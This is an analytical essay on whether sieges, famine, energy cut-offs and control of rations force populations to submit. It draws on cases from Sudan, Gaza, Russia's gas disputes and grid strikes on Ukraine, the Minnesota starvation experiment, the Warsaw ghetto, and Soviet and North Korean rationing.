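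In Sudan, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces besieged El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in the Darfur region, from about May 2024. People ate animal feed, and international food experts later confirmed a famine there. Residents had good reason to doubt that surrender would save them, because the same force had carried out massacres in another Darfur city, Geneina, in 2023. Hunger weakened El Fasher, but it held out for about 18 months, until the attackers captured the army's headquarters in an assault on 26 October 2025 and killed large numbers of civilians.

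### Gaza

Israel announced a "complete siege" of Gaza on 9 October 2023, two days after Hamas, the armed group that governed the territory, led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Israel let in limited aid later that month, but bombing, ground fighting and severe restrictions on supplies continued until a ceasefire in January 2025.

Israel's demand was unusually clear in the next cut-off. On 2 March 2025 it stopped all goods from entering Gaza after Hamas refused an American proposal to extend the first phase of the ceasefire. By early April all 25 bakeries supported by the United Nations had closed. Hamas released one Israeli-American hostage in May after talks with the United States, but it did not accept the proposal. Israel let some aid back in after 11 weeks, under international pressure.

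On 22 August 2025 the IPC, the international system for classifying food crises, confirmed famine in Gaza governorate, which includes Gaza City, and found more than half a million people in catastrophic hunger across the territory. Israel rejected the finding and denied using starvation as a weapon. In October Hamas agreed to a ceasefire and released the remaining living hostages in return for Palestinian prisoners. By then Israel was also attacking Gaza City, and the United States and several Muslim governments were pressing both sides, so it is impossible to tell how much hunger contributed to the agreement. The 11-week blockade is a better test because Israel tied relief to a specific demand, and it failed. Civilians bore most of the hunger, but Hamas's leaders decided whether to accept the demand.

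### From lawful tactic to war crime

For most of history the laws of war allowed all of this. The Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863 during the American Civil War, permitted starving the enemy, "armed or unarmed", to make them submit sooner. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Wilhelm von Leeb, who had commanded the German forces around Leningrad. The tribunal wrote that "we might wish the law were otherwise", but held that even firing on civilians to stop them leaving a besieged city was not a crime at the time.

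The Geneva Conventions of 1949 placed only limited restrictions on cutting off supplies. Governments had to let through medical supplies, and food for young children and pregnant women, unless they feared that the enemy would benefit. In 1977, two additional treaties banned the starvation of civilians as a method of war, one covering wars between states and the other civil wars. The treaties also protect crops, livestock, drinking water and other things civilians need to survive. In 1998 the Rome Statute made starving civilians as a method of war a war crime in wars between states, and a 2019 amendment extended this to civil wars for countries that ratify it.

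The law still allows armies to besiege enemy soldiers, so when civilians are trapped with them, much depends on the commander's intent. Akande and Gillard (2019), in *Conflict-induced food insecurity and the war crime of starvation of civilians*, argue that the general ban covers only methods whose purpose is to starve civilians, though narrower rules can apply without that purpose. According to Khan, the courts have not settled whether a commander must want civilians to starve or need only know that they will.

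No international court has yet given a judgment on starvation as a war crime. The International Criminal Court's November 2024 arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, include this charge, which both men deny. In Germany, five men are on trial over the siege of Yarmouk, a Palestinian district of Damascus. One is charged with starvation for allegedly beating civilians who were trying to reach food aid.

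## Do cuts in gas and electricity make a country give in?

A country that sells gas through a pipeline can cut off a neighbour by closing a valve, without besieging it. Russia has done this several times since 2006, usually in winter. Since October 2022 it has also tried to black out Ukraine with missiles and drones. The gas cuts won Russia better prices but hardly any political concessions. The strikes on the grid have caused far more hardship, but by early December 2026 they had not made Ukraine accept Russia's terms.

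### Russia's gas cuts

| Cut | What Russia demanded | Length | What it got | How buyers coped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2006 | $230 per 1,000 cubic metres instead of $50 | 3 days | $95 | Took gas from the pipelines to Europe |
| Ukraine, 2009 | Disputed debts and a much higher price | 19 days | A ten-year contract with prices tied to oil | Used stored gas |
| European Union, 2021–22 | Approval of a pipeline, payment through a Russian bank, then an end to sanctions | Cut-offs from April 2022, mostly never reversed | Many buyers accepted the payment system | Imported liquefied gas, bought more from Norway, used less |
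| Transnistria, 2025 | $709 million that Russia said Moldova owed | 1 month | No payment | Burned coal and wood, then received gas paid for by the EU |

In 2006 Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, demanded that Ukraine pay close to European prices. Ukrainians had recently elected a president who favoured closer ties with the West, while Belarus, a loyal ally, still paid about $47 per thousand cubic metres, which makes it hard to see the demand as purely commercial. But most of the gas Russia sold to the European Union crossed Ukraine in the same pipelines. When Gazprom reduced the flow, supplies also fell in Austria, Hungary and Slovakia, and within two days it began restoring the gas.

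Gazprom held out longer in 2009. It stopped Ukraine's gas on 1 January, accused Ukraine of stealing from the transit pipelines, and on 7 January stopped the gas for Europe as well. Ukraine had plenty of gas in storage and reversed its pipelines to send it from the west to the factories in the east. Bulgaria and Slovakia, which had no part in the dispute, fared worse, and both talked about restarting nuclear reactors they had closed.

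The contract that ended the dispute was the biggest concession Russia won by cutting off gas. It required Ukraine to pay for a large minimum quantity whether it used the gas or not. In April 2010, struggling with the price, Ukraine extended Russia's lease on the naval base at Sevastopol in Crimea by 25 years in return for a discount of about 30 per cent. Russia won this political concession without cutting off gas again. It cancelled the discount in 2014, after annexing Crimea. Ukraine began importing gas through Slovakia that September and stopped buying directly from Russia in November 2015.

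Russia's pressure on the European Union began more quietly. During 2021 Gazprom met its contracts but sold little extra gas, and it left the storage sites it ran in Europe unusually empty. That October, President Putin said more gas could flow almost at once if Germany approved Nord Stream 2, a new pipeline under the Baltic Sea. Germany suspended the approval two days before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

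Putin then demanded that European buyers pay through a Russian bank, which would convert their money into roubles. Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria in April for refusing, and later Finland and companies in the Netherlands and Denmark. Large buyers in Germany and Italy agreed, which required little of them, but Gazprom still reduced the flow to Germany in June and July and stopped it at the end of August. Gazprom blamed faulty turbines, and the Kremlin said full supplies would not return until the West lifted its sanctions. Buyers who had complied with one demand lost their gas anyway, which gave them little reason to comply with the next.

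The EU kept its sanctions. In August 2022 the wholesale price of gas passed €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times its usual level, and governments spent hundreds of billions of euros protecting consumers. Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied gas before the end of the year. Over the winter, helped by mild weather, EU countries used about 18 per cent less gas than usual. Russia's share of the EU's gas imports fell from about 45 per cent in 2021 to about 15 per cent in 2023, so carrying out the threat left Russia much less able to make another one.

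In Transnistria, Russia's own supporters lost their gas supply. Pro-Russian separatists have controlled this strip of Moldova since the early 1990s, and it hardly paid for the gas that Gazprom supplied. On 1 January 2025, Ukraine let its last transit contract with Gazprom expire. Gazprom could have sent the gas through Turkey and the Balkans instead, but it refused unless Moldova paid the $709 million it said it was owed. An audit commissioned by Moldova had put the debt at less than $10 million.

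Transnistria's separatist authorities turned off central heating and hot water, most factories closed, and the power station switched to coal but could not prevent blackouts. The rest of Moldova lost its main source of cheap electricity and bought from Romania at a higher price, but it did not pay Russia. Gas paid for by the EU reached Transnistria on 1 February, and later that month Russia financed new deliveries through a Hungarian company. Many Moldovans thought the real aim of the cut was to turn voters against their pro-European government, which kept its majority in September's election.

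Russia's gas cuts worked best when it demanded money from a buyer with no other supplier. Those cases resemble the trade disputes that Pape left out of his count of sanctions, because Ukraine only had to decide what the gas was worth.

### Attacks on power systems in earlier wars

A foreign supplier cannot black out a country that generates its own electricity, so armies have bombed power stations instead. In *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994), Thomas Griffith, a US Air Force officer, examined American attacks on power systems from the Second World War to the Gulf War. Planners had hoped to lower civilian morale, put pressure on leaders, hamper armies or slow weapons production. Griffith thought only slowing weapons production was a sound aim, and only in a long war against a country that makes its own weapons and gets no outside help.

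In June 1952, American aircraft knocked out about nine-tenths of North Korea's power supply, partly to speed up truce talks. The armistice came 13 months later. North Vietnam lost most of its generating capacity in 1967 but kept essential services running with small diesel generators. In 1991, bombing shut down most of Iraq's grid, but Iraq left Kuwait only after a ground attack. The Iraqi army had its own generators, but civilians lost clean water and sewage treatment, and disease spread after the war.

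Power cuts may have helped NATO force Serbian troops out of Kosovo in 1999. NATO blacked out much of Serbia that May, and the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, accepted its terms a month later. By then Russia had stopped backing him, NATO was discussing a ground invasion, and the bombing had lasted more than ten weeks, so nobody can say how much the blackouts contributed.

### Russia's strikes on Ukraine's grid

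Russia began its large-scale strikes on Ukraine's power system on 10 October 2022. That November, the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Ukraine's leaders could end civilians' suffering by meeting Russia's requirements. In the same month the strikes stopped nuclear, thermal and hydroelectric plants and halted trains, according to *Surviving the winter* (2022) by OSW, a Polish research institute that specialises in eastern Europe. Some city officials were openly discussing evacuations.

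Before the invasion, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts of generating capacity that operators could turn up or down on demand. It lost 19 gigawatts in the first year through occupation and damage, and strikes in spring 2024 left it with 12, according to the International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025). Repairs then added several gigawatts, and the energy ministry expected to have 17.6 gigawatts of all kinds for the winter of 2025–26.

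The winter of 2025–26 was Ukraine's worst of the war so far. OSW's *Racing against the next winter* (2026) estimates that Russia damaged or destroyed power plants with a combined capacity of 9 gigawatts. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine restores nearly half of power generation wiped out by Russia* (2026) reported that Ukraine could generate only about 11 gigawatts in January 2026, while winter demand peaked at 18.

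At times, people in Ukraine had electricity for only a couple of hours a day, according to the UN's *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026). Some outages lasted more than 24 hours. In Kyiv, several breakdowns each left around 6,000 of the city's 11,000 apartment blocks without heat for days, affecting about 2 million people. OSW reports that many homes cooled to 12°C. Workers had to drain the radiators to stop them freezing, and old pipes often burst when hot water returned.

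### How Ukraine kept going

Ukraine connected its grid to Europe's in March 2022, and by the winter of 2025–26 imports from its neighbours covered about a fifth of its electricity consumption. In February nearly half of those imports came from Hungary. Hungary and Slovakia used this dependence to put pressure on Ukraine. They threatened to stop exporting electricity unless Russian oil again reached them through a pipeline across Ukraine, where a Russian attack had damaged a pumping station. Neither carried out the threat, though Slovakia ended an emergency power agreement that Ukraine had seldom used.

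Generators filled part of the remaining gap, but they needed fuel, and Ukraine's only working refinery had closed. The country imported almost all its petrol and diesel, from enough countries that Russia could not cut off the supply. In December 2025 and January 2026 these imports reached nearly a million tonnes a month, and OSW thinks generators were the main reason. Russia also attacked gas production. The worst strikes temporarily cut output by 40 to 60 per cent, but over the whole of 2025 output fell by only about 7 per cent, and Ukraine imported gas to make up the difference.

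Ukrainian repair crews restored some plants more than once, and had rebuilt 4 of the 9 gigawatts lost by early April 2026. The government has opened heated shelters since the first winter, although OSW found far too few of them in 2022. The government is also spreading generation across many small plants, which are harder to destroy than a few large ones. REACH (2025), a humanitarian research group, found that experience and equipment such as generators had made Ukrainians more resilient, but warned that a severe crisis could overwhelm these measures.

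Griffith thought attacks on a country's electricity supply might work if the country was isolated. Ukraine, however, receives weapons, electricity, fuel and money from abroad, so blackouts at home can stop only part of its war production.

### The grid in autumn 2026

Ukraine began the next heating season in a weak position. The energy ministry had planned to restore 6.2 of the 9 gigawatts, according to the business site Delo.ua. But in September Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, a former head of the grid operator Ukrenergo, said the country could generate only 60 per cent of the electricity it needed, as Bondarenko (2026) reported in the Ukrainian magazine Focus.

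The research group DiXi forecast that, even in mild weather with no serious new damage to power plants, Ukraine would be short of electricity in 8 per cent of hours between November 2026 and March 2027, or about 290 hours, by up to 2.57 gigawatts. If the attacks intensified, it would be short in 68 per cent of hours, or about 2,464, by up to 5.67 gigawatts. A long cold spell could raise the maximum to 6.67 gigawatts. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*, DiXi's research director said the mild forecast left out damage to the substations that supply large cities, so it may be too optimistic.

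Russia made its largest attack yet on Kyiv's energy supply on 3 November, according to *'Kyiv is not ready for this'* (Doluda, 2026). *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that by 14 November almost 700,000 families across Ukraine had no power and repairs near the capital were taking four days. It also reports that only a third of the country's transformers had protection against strikes. DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, reconnected nearly 8 million households in Kyiv and four regions that month, though this total probably counts many homes several times.

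On 1 December another attack cut off electricity, heat and water in parts of Kyiv. Eleven hospitals switched to their own generators, boilers and wells, according to UA.News' *Kyiv is experiencing widespread power, water, and heating outages* (2026). Heat and water were back to normal the next day, according to the news agency UNN (2026), but power was still short and heated shelters were open in five districts. DTEK said cold weather had pushed demand above what the damaged network could carry, and that crews had to stop work during air raid alerts.

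### Would Ukrainians give in to get the power back?

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) asked people to imagine that Russia tried to leave Ukrainians without electricity, heat and sewerage in winter. They could choose to continue armed resistance even if some people had to go without these services for a time, or to accept any Russian demand so that people would have them, even if that looked like defeat.

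In the survey of 16–25 October 2026, 76 per cent chose to continue, 15 per cent would have accepted any demand, and 9 per cent were undecided, according to the KIIS press release *Russian strikes on Ukraine, Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries* (Grushetskyi, 2026). KIIS interviewed 828 adults by phone, choosing mobile numbers at random, and gives a margin of error of up to 4.4 percentage points. The results had barely changed since August and September, when 77 per cent of 1,003 people chose to continue and 12 per cent to comply.

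Support for fighting on was highest in Kyiv, at 84 per cent, despite the strikes there. It was lowest in the east, where it fell from 68 to 58 per cent between the two surveys, while support for complying rose from 15 to 24 per cent. KIIS cautions that regional differences are within the margin of error in a sample this size. Still, the east has suffered some of the heaviest damage, so a further fall there would be an early sign that the pressure was working.

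Support for fighting on has fallen over the longer term, though the survey questions differ. In October 2022, 86 per cent wanted to fight on despite the shelling, and 10 per cent wanted talks to stop it, even if that meant concessions. Grushetskyi (2026) uses that survey as the starting point in *Ukraine's actions in the event of Russian attempts*. The alternative offered in 2026 was much harsher, accepting any demand at all, yet slightly more people chose it, so resolve has probably weakened more than the figures suggest.

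KIIS also regularly asks how long people are ready to endure the war. The share answering "as long as necessary" was above 70 per cent in the first two years. It was 65 per cent in late January 2026, during the worst outages, and 63 per cent in October. In Kyiv it rose from 61 to 69 per cent between April and the summer, during a campaign of missile strikes, and Grushetskyi concludes that the attacks strengthened people's resolve. But the share rose even more in western Ukraine, from 49 to 60 per cent, so something other than the strikes on Kyiv may explain the change. Each survey also includes only about 80 to 100 people from Kyiv, if the city's share of the sample matches its share of the population.

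In an October survey, 92 per cent of Ukrainians said Russia was trying to wreck the economy and make life unbearable to force a surrender, according to Censor.NET's *56% of Ukrainians do not expect war to end before second half* (2026). But they expect to lose a great deal by surrendering. In January, 69 per cent told KIIS that they saw the war as a threat to their nation's existence, the German broadcaster DW reported. In the household calculation, that makes *V* very large and *q* very small, so even a freezing winter may not make households give in.

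People can refuse to surrender and still accept a compromise. In September, 69 per cent of Ukrainians said they would support a ceasefire along the current front line if Ukraine did not legally recognise Russia's conquests, kept strengthening its army and continued towards membership of the EU and NATO. The share certain of victory had fallen from 60 to 47 per cent since late July (Doluda, *Despite intensified Russian attacks, 62% of Ukrainians ready to endure war*, 2026). In a late November poll by the Rating group, 50 per cent thought peace more important than any victory and 40 per cent thought the opposite (UA.News, *Half of Ukrainians Consider Peace More Important Than Any Victory*, 2026). The KIIS question offered no middle option, which pushes people who would accept a compromise towards the answer about fighting on.

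The surveys also leave out people under Russian occupation and those who have gone abroad since the invasion. These groups may include many of the people least able to bear the shortages. People whose phones are dead in a blackout cannot answer, and some may not want to tell a stranger in wartime that they would surrender. KIIS accepts that war adds errors beyond the formal margin but considers the results highly representative.

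The surveys mainly record what people say they would want the country to do, and there is less evidence of what people have done. RBC-Ukraine's *No electricity, no heat* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey by the research company Gradus in which 87 per cent said they had not moved because of the attacks on energy, but 18 per cent of Kyiv's residents and 21 per cent of people in the east had left home for a time. The news site hromadske found that some Kyiv families have since bought solar panels and generators or prepared country houses for the winter. These preparations suggest that they expect more blackouts and do not expect the government to give in to stop them.

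## What does long hunger do to people's ability to resist?

Most of the Ukrainians who told pollsters they would endure a winter without electricity and heat still had food. Months of hunger are a different kind of pressure because they weaken the bodies and minds of the people deciding whether to hold out. The most detailed evidence comes from two 1940s studies, one of healthy volunteers at an American university and the other of starving patients in the Warsaw ghetto.

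### The Minnesota experiment

In 1944 the American physiologist Ancel Keys wanted to know how best to feed the starving people whom Allied armies would find in Europe. He also liked to say that starved people "can't be taught Democracy", according to Simon & Schuster, which published a history of his experiment. He and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota recruited 36 conscientious objectors, many of whom belonged to pacifist churches.

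The men ate normally for 12 weeks, which meant about 3,500 calories a day because they were so active. Keys then roughly halved their food for 24 weeks. The usual figure is 1,570 calories a day, though *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* (Hemstreet and Weisz, 2024) gives 1,600 to 1,800. Meals were mostly bread, potatoes, turnips and macaroni, like the food in wartime Europe. The men also had to walk 22 miles a week and do cleaning work. A 20-week recovery period followed.

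The men lost about a quarter of their weight, which would have taken the average man from 69 kilograms to about 52. Their strength in a back-lifting test fell by 21 per cent, according to *Tailoring nutrition therapy to illness and recovery*. This figure may understate how much their capacity for work fell, because one pull on a machine demands much less than a day's digging. By the end, every man was unsteady on his feet and unable to do hard physical work.

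Within two months, a cheerful group of men became irritable, depressed and unable to concentrate, according to *Similarities and differences regarding acute anorexia nervosa and semi-starvation*. They spent more time alone because dealing with others was "too tiring". They put off decisions, avoided planning or joining social activities, and became preoccupied with food. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* recounts that some also became reckless, going on spending sprees and reporting violent impulses.

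Several men broke the diet. One 24-year-old secretly bought milkshakes and ice cream in town, and when Keys confronted him he broke down and threatened to kill Keys and himself. He recovered after a few days of normal food in hospital. Keys then stopped the men from going out alone. He eventually dropped four of the 36 men from the study, so averages for the other 32 probably understate how badly hunger affected the group.

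People in this state might lash out, but they would find it hard to organise a revolt, which takes planning, patience and being around other people. This is an inference, since Keys did not test whether hungry men were more likely to obey. His observations suggest that hunger can also weaken obedience. The men believed in the experiment and had agreed to its rules, but he still had to watch them to make sure they kept to the diet.

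### What the volunteers were spared

Unlike people under siege, the men in the Minnesota Starvation Experiment had chosen to take part and knew when the hunger would end. Doctors monitored them, their rooms were heated, and nobody was shooting at them or withholding food from their children. They never had to compete for food. Of the 36 men, 18 were still alive in 2003–04, and all of them told interviewers that they would do it again, according to *They starved so that others be better fed* (2005).

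These differences make the experiment a poor guide to how fast a city would break down, but they help isolate the effect of hunger. The men became withdrawn and listless without the fear, grief or disease of a real famine. Most real famines would presumably affect people sooner and more severely.

People under blockade may have one advantage over the Minnesota volunteers, who had no enemy to defy. Anger or a cause may give them strength to resist. In Germany in 1917, many townspeople ate about as little as the volunteers did, or less, but metalworkers still went on strike when the government cut the bread ration. A diet like this leaves people able to protest for months, even if it makes them worse at organising.

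### Hunger disease in the Warsaw ghetto

*The Warsaw ghetto hunger study* (Fischer, 2022) reports that the German occupiers of Poland confined about 450,000 Jews in the ghetto and set them an official ration of 180 calories a day, compared with 2,600 for Germans. The ghetto doctors estimated that smuggling raised actual consumption to an average of about 800 calories. That was half the Minnesota diet, and the hunger had no foreseeable end.

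In February 1942 Dr Israel Milejkowski and most of the ghetto's other doctors began a secret study of the patients they could not feed. They selected people who had no illness except hunger, 100 of them according to Hemstreet and Weisz and 140 according to The Correspondent, a journalism site. The doctors also drew on 3,600 autopsies carried out since 1940, including 500 on people who had died of starvation alone. Adults living on 800 calories a day weighed 30 to 40 kilograms on average, at most half their previous weight.

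At first, patients had an overwhelming craving for food. Later the craving eased, and they became apathetic and weak and lay curled up in bed. Their hearts slowed and their temperatures dropped as their bodies saved energy. Starving children stopped playing, moved slowly and became sad and quarrelsome.

Starving people did not lose their desire for food. *The Physical, Mental, and Social Effects of Hunger*, a chapter on life in the Warsaw, Łódź and Kraków ghettos, quotes doctors who observed that patients took no interest in anything "until they saw food", when some became aggressive. Offers of food could presumably still influence people who no longer responded to anything else.

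The historian Emanuel Ringelblum, who ran a secret archive in the Warsaw ghetto, wondered why so many people were dying of hunger without resisting. He described a refugee who stopped in front of every bakery and dreamed of bread, but had otherwise become resigned and apathetic. In Łódź, the young diarist David Sierakowiak wrote that he could hardly read any more and counted the time from one meal to the next.

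The study is evidence that hunger had not destroyed everyone's ability to act together. The doctors were hungry themselves, and the Germans had forbidden Jews to do research. When the Germans began deporting people to the Treblinka death camp in July 1942 and destroyed the hospitals, the surviving doctors met at night in the cemetery buildings to write up their results, which they smuggled out of the ghetto. According to *Merry Fitzpatrick and Irv Rosenberg rediscover book on starvation in Warsaw Ghetto*, nearly all of them were dead within a year.

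The Warsaw ghetto revolted in April 1943, when several hundred fighters attacked the German troops who had come to deport the last residents. They fought for almost a month. The worst period of hunger, in 1941 and early 1942, had passed without an uprising. By 1943 the deportations had taken most of the population, including many of the weakest, and the people who remained knew they would be killed if they obeyed.

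### How communities stop sharing

Hungry people seldom face a shortage alone, so much depends on how long they keep helping each other. In 1980 the anthropologist Robert Dirks reviewed what was known about behaviour in famines and divided it into three stages: alarm, resistance and exhaustion. He took the names from the physiologist Hans Selye's account of how the body reacts to stress. "Resistance" here means holding on to what one has, not defying a ruler.

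The table follows the summary by the anthropologists Thomas, Paine and Brenton, who combined Dirks's stages with other research.

| Stage | Sharing | Getting food | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | People share more than usual and call on distant friends and relatives | They work harder, try new sources of food and travel for wages | They look to leaders for solutions, and riots and rebellions are most likely |
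| Resistance | Households share only with close relatives and stop helping the poor and the old | They hide their stocks and avoid heavy work, and theft increases | Leaders rely more on force or lose their positions, and unrest becomes less organised |
| Exhaustion | Family members compete for food, and some abandon children or elderly relatives | They hoard individually and move as little as possible | Leaders lose their role, and people become fatalistic |

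People in the second stage also use up the things they would need to recover. Thomas and colleagues describe how Hausa farmers in northern Nigeria responded to a shortage. They first ate famine foods such as cassava and borrowed grain from relatives. Then they worked for wages and sold small animals, borrowed from merchants, and sold furniture and tools. Finally they mortgaged their land, sold it and left. Richer neighbours bought the animals and land cheaply, so a famine could leave the poor dependent on these neighbours for years.

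The stages are a useful summary, but they don't predict when each change will happen. Dirks drew them from many famines, and Thomas and colleagues warn against generalising because groups enter a shortage with different resources and expectations. People in Minnesota and patients in Warsaw both became withdrawn, which supports the last stage, but Dirks may have made the process look more orderly than it was by fitting it to Selye's scheme.

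In *Towards a Social Theory of Genocidal Starvation* (World Peace Foundation, 2025), Alex de Waal suggests that mass starvation could be defined as the point when people fight for bread instead of sharing it. Survivors remember turning hungry nieces and nephews away from the door, or buying medicine for one child and not another. Lidiya Ginzburg, who lived through the siege of Leningrad, wrote that love disappeared from the city "much like sugar or matches".

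He is also astonished by how much hunger people will endure before they break basic rules. Parents starve themselves to feed their children, and some people die rather than steal or eat forbidden food. Life in the ghettos supports both observations. A woman who was a girl in Łódź recalled that her parents sent her to take the children's soup to a dying stranger, and that she envied the stranger every spoonful. But guardians, and even some parents, took food from children under eight.

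De Waal argues that besiegers use this breakdown deliberately. The strongest people starve last, so children die first, then adult civilians, then armed men. If 50,000 fighters are in an enclave of 2 million people, a besieger would have to starve the other 1.95 million before the fighters died. He thinks this is so unlikely that the purpose of such a siege must be to turn the community against the defenders who refuse to surrender.

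This may explain why a besieger would starve civilians, but it does not show that the tactic works. The fighters are still fed and armed after civilians have become too weak to challenge them. Hunger also weakens the trust between households, which makes an uprising less likely but can prevent a surrender too, because households that would give in together may refuse to do so alone.

### Why expensive food causes riots but famine rarely causes revolution

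In a 2015 study, the agricultural economist Marc Bellemare found that higher food prices led to more unrest, but large price swings did not. He compared monthly food prices from 1990 to 2011 with the number of news reports about food-related unrest. Because riots can themselves raise prices, he used natural disasters, which damage harvests and which rioters cannot cause, to isolate the effect of prices. This method assumes that disasters affect unrest only through prices, which may not be entirely true, since people can also riot over a government's poor response to a flood.

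In 2011, Marco Lagi, Karla Bertrand and Yaneer Bar-Yam noticed that riots had clustered in 2008 and 2011, when the United Nations' index of world food prices was above about 210, and proposed that protests become likely above that threshold. Two price peaks are very little evidence for a threshold, and the Arab uprisings of 2011 had many other causes.

In a 2015 study of 55 large cities in Africa and Asia between 1961 and 2010, Cullen Hendrix and Stephan Haggard found that high world food prices were more likely to bring unrest in democracies than in autocracies. They suggest this is because autocratic governments more often keep food cheap for city residents, and because protesters in democracies have more freedom to act.

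All three studies are about people who can still buy food but have to pay more for it, which puts them in Dirks's first stage. They have the strength to march, can still rely on their neighbours, and live close together in cities. They also have a realistic goal, because a government can lower the price of bread within days. Famines may also begin with rising prices. In Bangladesh in 1974, news of flood damage led people to hoard grain, and its price doubled between February and June, before the famine, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2012). The economist Amartya Sen placed unrest in the first of three phases of the Bengal famine of the 1940s, before deaths from starvation peaked.

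By the time large numbers are dying, the people with the most reason to revolt are the least able to. Many have left home to look for food, and those who stay are competing with their neighbours for it, while soldiers and police usually still eat.

Weakness only partly explains the lack of revolts during famines. Protests that lower food prices may prevent a famine, so many of the famines that do happen are ones where protest had already failed or was too dangerous. In places such as the Soviet Union, where the state had already exiled many potential leaders, the lack of revolts may reflect repression as much as starvation.

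Hunger can still help to bring down a government when it moves people who are not starving to act. In Ethiopia, famine killed large numbers of peasants in the northern provinces in the early 1970s, and soldiers overthrew Emperor Haile Selassie in September 1974. Anger about the famine contributed, but the starving villages had little part in the revolution. It began in the towns and barracks, with army mutinies over pay and conditions and a taxi drivers' strike over fuel prices.

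### Too weak to rebel, too weak to work

A controller that wants only submission might be satisfied with people too exhausted to resist. But a controller that needs grain, labour or other work from them has a problem, because hunger severe enough to prevent a revolt also leaves people unable to do that work. After 24 weeks on half rations, no man in the Minnesota starvation experiment could do hard physical labour. In the Łódź ghetto, gravediggers became too weak to bury the dead on time, and Ukraine's hungriest areas were badly prepared for sowing in 1933.

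Some rulers have forced starving people to work, including in the German ghettos and camps. They used armed guards and could replace the workers who died. A controller without guards, or one that needed skilled workers such as electrical engineers, could not treat people this way for long. Starving people who cannot concentrate or make decisions will do complicated work badly, even if they want to obey.

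According to de Waal, a healthy adult with no food takes 60 to 80 days to starve to death, and children and frail people die sooner. Survivors are still in danger when food returns, because they cannot safely go straight back to normal meals. The Warsaw doctors found that when severely starved patients suddenly received more food, their metabolism recovered faster than their hearts, and some died of heart failure. After British troops liberated the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp in April 1945, perhaps a quarter of the prisoners died within days. Typhus and tuberculosis were also widespread, so nobody knows how many of these deaths the food caused.

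Even a controller that keeps its promise may therefore be unable to undo the harm, and people who have watched others die after being fed may not believe that it tried. People recover more fully from milder hunger. In most of the Minnesota volunteers, the depression and irritability faded once they were eating properly again. This recovery creates a different problem for the controller, because food that makes people fit to work also gives them back the energy and concentration to organise against whoever starved them.

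## Can control of rations buy loyalty?

A ruler who wants people's labour has to keep feeding them, but can still choose who gets food and what they must do for it. Governments have supplied food selectively in this way for years or decades.

A family with a ration card has its own ration to lose, unlike a family in a besieged town. The government has to cut off only a few people for the rest to notice. Families also do much of the government's paperwork, reporting their names, ages, address and workplace because they want to eat. Anyone who avoids the register or moves without permission gets no food. Rations also make it easier to trust the government to keep supplying food, since people who received it last month have some reason to expect it next month.

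The strength of this hold depends on what food costs elsewhere. Losing the ration is a nuisance if a market sells flour for about the same price, but a disaster if the flour there costs a month's wages. Officials can learn from their records that someone turned up for work, but not what that person thinks of them. The best evidence about loyalty is what people say and do when they no longer fear losing their food.

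### Soviet ration cards

The Soviet state rationed food during the civil war, then from 1929 to 1935, and again from 1941 to 1947. *End of Rationing*, an article in the online archive Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, describes each period as an improvised response to shortages that ended when conditions improved. But once there was too little food for everyone, officials had to decide whom to feed first. Osokina (2020) writes in *A hierarchy of consumption* that the government refused to feed everyone when it introduced nationwide rationing in 1931.

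Soviet rationing in the early 1930s favoured industry. Officials ranked cities and factories on lists, and from spring 1932 the state guaranteed bread only to people on the top two lists. Most peasants had no ration cards. Osokina, in *Our daily bread*, calls this system "the carrot and the stick of the industrialization drive". During the Second World War, manual workers, office workers, dependants and young children received different amounts, including in besieged Leningrad.

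In November 1932, the Soviet government ordered factories to dismiss anyone who missed a single day's work without good reason, and to take away the worker's ration card and factory housing. Managers who were short of workers often ignored the order. Many workers kept moving to factories with better supplies, drawn by the rations rather than by loyalty to the state. There is little direct evidence of what they felt, because nobody could run an honest opinion poll under Stalin.

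### North Korea's distribution system

North Korea went much further. Its government suppressed private trade in grain and fed 60 to 70 per cent of the population through its Public Distribution System, according to *Famine in North Korea* (Haggard and Noland, 2007). Most of the others were farmers, who kept part of the harvest. In 1992 a kilogram of rice cost 0.08 won from the state and 25 won on the market. The market price was about 35 per cent of the average monthly wage, so hardly anyone in a city could afford to live outside the system.

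The official rations at the beginning of the 1990s were as follows.

| Group | Grain per day | Rice to maize in Pyongyang | Rice to maize elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special security forces | 800 grams | 7:3 | 7:3 |
| Heavy labourers | 800 grams | 6:4 | 3:7 |
| High officials | 700 grams | All rice | All rice |
| Soldiers | 700 grams | 6:4 | 3:7 |
| Other labourers and office workers | 600 grams | 6:4 | 3:7 |
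| Old and disabled people | 300 grams | 6:4 | 3:7 |

These rations depended on age, job and place, not directly on loyalty. But the government also sorted families into "core", "wavering" and "hostile" classes, largely according to their parents' and grandparents' backgrounds. A family's class affected its members' schooling, jobs and chances of joining the party. From the late 1950s the government moved many families classed as hostile to remote areas, while core families had a better chance of living in Pyongyang, where the grain was better.

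This link between politics and food was a weak incentive in one respect. People could lose their position through disobedience, but they had little hope of improving it by being especially obedient, because they could not change their family background.

North Korea's ration system was failing before the famine of the mid-1990s, which Haggard and Noland estimate killed between 600,000 and 1 million people. After Soviet aid ended, the government cut most rations by 10 per cent, then by another 10 per cent in 1992. A South Korean Buddhist charity interviewed 1,019 refugees in 1997 and 1998. Of those who could give a date, 64 per cent said regular distribution had stopped by the end of 1994, and 94 per cent by the end of 1995. Refugees in a Johns Hopkins University study recalled getting about 150 grams a day in 1994 and 30 grams in 1997. It takes about 457 grams of grain to provide 1,600 calories,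 roughly what volunteers in the Minnesota starvation experiment ate each day. Many of the refugees came from the north-east, where shortages were especially bad, so the average ration nationwide was probably higher.

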